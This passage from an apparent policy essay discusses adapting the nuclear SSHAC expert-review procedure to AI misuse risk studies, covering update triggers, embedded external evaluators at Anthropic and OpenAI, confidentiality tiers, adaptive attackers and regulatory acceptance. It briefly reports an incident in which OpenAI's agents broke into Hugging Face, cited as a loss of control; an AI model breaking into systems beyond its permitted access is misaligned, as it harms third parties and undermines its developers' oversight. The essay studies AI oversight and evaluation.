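| Values | Both readings of the test with their weights, the three success rates, and the reasons for each |
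| Rejected model | Using the completion rate on the practice network as the success rate against real firms, and why it received no weight |
| Result | A mean of 0.18, with 0.20 and 0.154 for the two readings |
| Main disagreement | What the test implies about the help attackers get in practice |
| Review | The reviewers' comments, the integrators' replies and the closing letter |
| Limits on use | Which attackers and firms the estimate covers, and how to carry the level of help over to later steps |
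| Reasons to reopen it | A new version of the AI system, a trial with real users or a change in firms' defences |

For a biosecurity node, the project might have to keep part of the evidence confidential and publish the rest.

The limits on use deserve a careful paragraph even in a very small project, because other people will reuse the number, as Anterola and colleagues reused the ransomware panel's. Someone who later finds 0.18 in a table may not know what it estimates unless the original question is written next to it.

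## What stands in the way of using the procedure for AI risk?

A study with separate roles would have to estimate risks that change within months. Most of the evidence belongs to AI companies, and some of it could help attackers. The study would also need people who are hard to find and an authority that can accept or reject the result.

### A study of years for systems that change in months

The large SSHAC studies usually took three or four years. In the practice network results that Anterola and colleagues list, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished no runs, but by April Mythos Preview had finished six of ten. Experts in a study that started in February would soon have been assessing the wrong kind of AI system.

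Earthquake studies go out of date too, only much more slowly. NRC calls a SSHAC study a "snapshot in time", and the US Department of Energy has its nuclear facilities re-evaluate their natural hazard assessments at least every ten years. To decide whether a study needs an update, a team first does a Level 1 study with the information now available. It then considers six questions:

- Have the data, models or methods changed?
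- Would the changes alter the inputs to the hazard calculation?
- Has the mean hazard changed?
- Do the technical arguments behind the inputs still hold?
- How does the new mean hazard compare with what the facility's designers assumed?
- Does the resulting risk exceed the facility's target?

The fourth question matters even if the mean hazard has not changed, because the reasons behind the earlier estimate may no longer hold. The answers lead to one of five outcomes. The last column of the table below lists suggested counterparts for AI, which NRC has not proposed.

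| Outcome | Reason in a seismic study | SSHAC level | Possible reason in an AI study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Many parts of the model are no longer defensible | 3 or 4 | Attackers use AI in ways that the modelled steps don't describe |
| Revise | New information affects a few parts | 2 or 3 | Firms adopt new defences |
| Refine | A regional model needs details of one site | 2 or 3 | A shared attack model needs the test results of one AI system |
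| Correct | The documents contain a non-technical error | None | The same |
| No update | The study still represents the defensible interpretations | None | A new system performs within the range already covered |

Refining a shared model looks the most useful for AI. AI companies could share a model of a ransomware attack, as nuclear plants share a regional earthquake model, and add only the probabilities for their own systems.

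A new release could trigger this work, but if every release did, the integrators would never finish. They could instead agree in advance on which results would reopen the study. In the earlier network example, the estimate of 0.28 for a much better AI system is outside the original range of 0.154 to 0.20, so it could start a revision. The integrators could record a result inside the range as a check.

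Anterola and colleagues do something similar for AI systems that automate AI research. They measure progress, establish a trend and check whether a new model departs from it. A misuse study could include the expected trend in its branches and be reopened when a system departs from it.

Even with a trigger, someone must decide what counts as a significant change. The NRC has no explicit rules for this and relies on expert judgment, backed by a written record. A developer that decided alone would have an incentive to judge every change insignificant.

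Waiting for a release may also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks can arise while a company is still using a model internally. Its example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo, which tests AI systems for such behaviour, says testing the final version could not have caught the problem. A trigger would therefore have to cover versions that only the developer can see.

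Triggers and a shared model could solve much of the speed problem once a study exists, but a first study at Level 3 would probably take too long. A small Level 2 study of a few important nodes seems more realistic.

### When the evidence belongs to the developers

Seismic integrators can draw on university and government data, and sometimes commission new fieldwork, but most of the evidence about an AI system's training and internal use exists only inside the company that built it. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on internal tests to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, so outsiders can hardly check the decision. If a company's staff served as resource experts, they could impartially describe every test they mentioned and still leave out one their employer didn't want to disclose.

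Outside reviewers have already obtained some of this evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reports that when it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a later report, also drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. SSHAC integrators would want the same kinds of information from resource experts. But METR was checking an assessment that Anthropic had written, which is closer to peer review than to integration.

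In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access". In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had become more open in the negotiations by then.

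Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had started work with employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. The details come partly from the evaluators themselves, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms differ a great deal:

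| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
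| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

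One of Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, would be a particular problem in a SSHAC study. Apollo Research may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. In a Level 2 SSHAC study, the interviewed expert confirms the written account. If the employer has to confirm it instead, an employee's candid remark about a badly designed test might never be recorded. Apollo Research can at least report that OpenAI declined to attest to something.

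Employees may also hesitate to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. A resource expert with that fear may answer every question correctly without volunteering any other information.

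An evaluator can also have interests in the outcome. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against such commercial ties. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

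METR's terms at Anthropic come close to what a study would need. METR's staff could act as resource experts who know the internal evidence without working for the developer. OpenAI's pilots would support narrower questions. In either case, the integrators should record what the company withheld and keep the logic-tree branches that the missing evidence might have ruled out. They could reasonably suspect that a company would have shown them favourable results, but companies also withhold information for reasons unrelated to the results.

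### Results that could help attackers

A SSHAC workshop can include 50 people, and an outsider has to be able to reproduce the calculation from the final report. That much openness could be dangerous in an AI misuse study, because the sensitivity analysis would show which steps hold attackers back the most, and the incident analysts' evidence would show why.

Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could help malicious actors, and other information, such as details of training and computing power, because it is commercially sensitive. A study should handle the two kinds separately. Integrators who have signed a confidentiality agreement can see commercial secrets, because the aim is only to keep the secrets from competitors. Instructions that could help somebody build a weapon may have to stay with a few people even inside the project.

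One solution is a panel whose members all hold security clearances and meet in private. Its proponents could still argue and its integrators weigh the arguments. But the clearances would exclude many specialists from an already small field, especially foreigners, and nobody outside could point out a paper the panel had missed. Readers of Klügel's attack on PEGASOS faced a mild version of this problem, because they could not check it against the study's report, which was not yet public.

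Tiered disclosure, which Jackson and colleagues favour, would give different readers different amounts of detail. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers for its evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights and much more access.

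SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest tier, so it has the least freedom to say that the company is wrong, and it works in the field where secrecy is easiest to justify. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

A SSHAC-style study could use tiers differently. The integrators and reviewers would see all the evidence, and whoever has to accept the study would get the full report. The public version would contain the question, the names, the values and the general reasons. The reviewers would add a statement on whether the hidden evidence affected the weights. They should also be free to disagree publicly without revealing the details, as METR can at Anthropic.

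Transluce's pilot already has two versions of its findings, and the unredacted one goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is supposed to be independent, but it is part of the organisation under review.

Companies may also want time to act before anyone publishes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixing what they find. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a probability has no such flaw to repair and could go out of date during a long delay.

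Every extra organisation with access gives attackers another target. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident.

The need for secrecy seems manageable in cybersecurity, because catalogues of attackers' methods are already public and defenders need much of the same information. In biology, outsiders probably could not reproduce the study, so its users would have to rely much more on the peer reviewers.

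### Attackers who change their plans

Criminals may respond to a better defence by trying something else, whereas strengthening a nuclear plant does not change where earthquakes occur. In an invented example, a gang has a 40% chance of success by one route and 25% by another. Defenders cut the first chance to 20%. A model that assumes the gang stays on the first route predicts a 20% success rate, but the gang switches routes and succeeds 25% of the time. If an AI system has meanwhile raised the second route's chance to 35%, the defence has reduced the gang's success rate by only five percentage points.

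Jackson and colleagues say that most current models show one likely attack against one assumed set of defences. But attackers and defenders may respond to each other for weeks within a single attack, and both sides' methods change from month to month. Modellers could add these responses to the model, but each addition needs more estimates. They could instead keep the model simple and update it often, though participants in the 2026 workshop doubted that the field had enough resources to keep up.

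In a study with separate roles, one proponent could argue as the attacker and explain how a gang would get around each defence. This might uncover a route that the model lacks, but it would not show the integrators how often real gangs would take it.

Seismologists disagree about faults and ground motion equations, but they agree on how to combine them into a hazard curve. AI risk modellers have no agreed method and can choose between event trees, which follow a sequence of successes and failures, and Bayesian networks, which link variables that depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues point out that standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Cybersecurity modellers can at least use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, but there is no equivalent for biological weapons.

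Correlations between parameters make AI risk modelling harder to divide between teams. Seismic teams can work separately because only a few quantities connect their models. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, so one capability affects several steps in a risk model. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and most current models assume none of them are. Until modellers know which connections matter, a mixed team is safer than two teams linked by an interface variable.

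Workshop participants expected the field to need several models. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should rise when models with different assumptions give similar results. But in the Swiss studies, two seismic models gave similar hazards while a combination of their parts gave a higher one. Comparing the models' parts as well as their totals would help to catch this problem. Jackson and colleagues also think two models can be useful if they rank the same defence as best, even when their estimates of total damage differ. Identifying the best defence is an easier goal for a first AI study than estimating the annual loss accurately.

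The roles would still be useful, because separating advocates from judges, discussing the evidence and recording the reasons work without a fixed hazard or a standard formula.

An AI study would mostly lack two other advantages of a seismic study. NRC expects a Level 3 study to remain stable for a significant period, but no one can promise that for an AI study. An AI study is also likely to leave out important scenarios, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current risk models give only lower bounds. A company can use a lower bound to compare defences, but not to show that an AI system is safe.

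### Who would do the work?

A Level 3 study with two teams needs at least 12 integrators and four reviewers, in addition to resource experts. Murray and colleagues had trouble finding nine cybersecurity specialists for a single ransomware model. An AI study would also need machine learning researchers, many of whom work for AI developers.

Recruitment is easier if a team can cover both fields collectively, or if several companies share one study. Money may be less of a problem than it was. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted by CNBC, thinks evaluators as a group still lack a viable business model.

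The same few organisations are also taking on most of the work. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, agreed to assess OpenAI's models and investigated incidents involving both companies' systems. If its staff supplied evidence for a study as resource experts, they could hardly also review that study. Seismology has long had this problem with its small circle of facilitators, and an AI study would start with even fewer people to choose from.

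Access to material doesn't help much if nobody has time to read it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) A SSHAC team that did the same would take responsibility for evidence that none of its members had read.

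There are probably enough people for a few small studies, which could take on junior researchers as observers and train them. There aren't enough to run a Level 3 study for every combination of AI system and attack.

### Who would accept the result?

US regulations require a site-specific hazard analysis for a nuclear plant, and NRC guidance names the SSHAC process as an acceptable way to produce one. The guidance is not legally binding, but a plant's owner can be fairly confident that the regulator will accept a properly conducted study, because it has already endorsed the procedure.

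The closest counterpart for AI is the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act, which calls on signatories to model and estimate systemic risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. Jackson and colleagues point out that Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that the field has no consensus on what they are. One developer could plausibly offer a study with separate roles while a competitor offers a few simulated experts and a spreadsheet, and the phrase is too vague to settle whether the latter is enough.

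The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for such models, could help by naming the procedures it will accept. Without prescribing SSHAC, it could require that the people who argue for an estimate not decide how much weight it gets, that outside reviewers follow the study from the start, and that the developer list the evidence it withheld.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to deal with catastrophic risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define these as risks of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. This definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but not how often such an event would be acceptable. A seismic engineer knows that the relevant shaking has an annual frequency of, for example, one in 10,000. Without a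 similar figure for AI, people could still disagree about whether a carefully estimated probability was too high.

The companies' own thresholds do not fill this gap. As Anterola and colleagues describe them, OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect, so a model could cross the first without crossing the second. The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit now, but enforcement would have to wait for an oversight body with the power to impose consequences.

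Courts can act in the meantime, though usually after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A lawsuit may make a developer more interested in a credible risk study, but it does not give anyone the job of checking the study before the company uses a new model.

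The Swiss plant owners jointly commissioned their own study, and a single AI developer could do the same. The developer could provide the evidence most easily, but it could also define the question narrowly. The regional earthquake study that the NRC, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry sponsored jointly is a better precedent. Several AI companies and a public body could share the cost of a common attack model, and each company could then refine it for its own systems under outside review.

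The sponsors of an AI study would still need someone who can reject its result. The Swiss regulator rejected the result of the plant owners' second study after they had spent more than five years on it. A board committee or an insurer could reject an AI study for its own purposes, but the developer could then take the same study to someone else.
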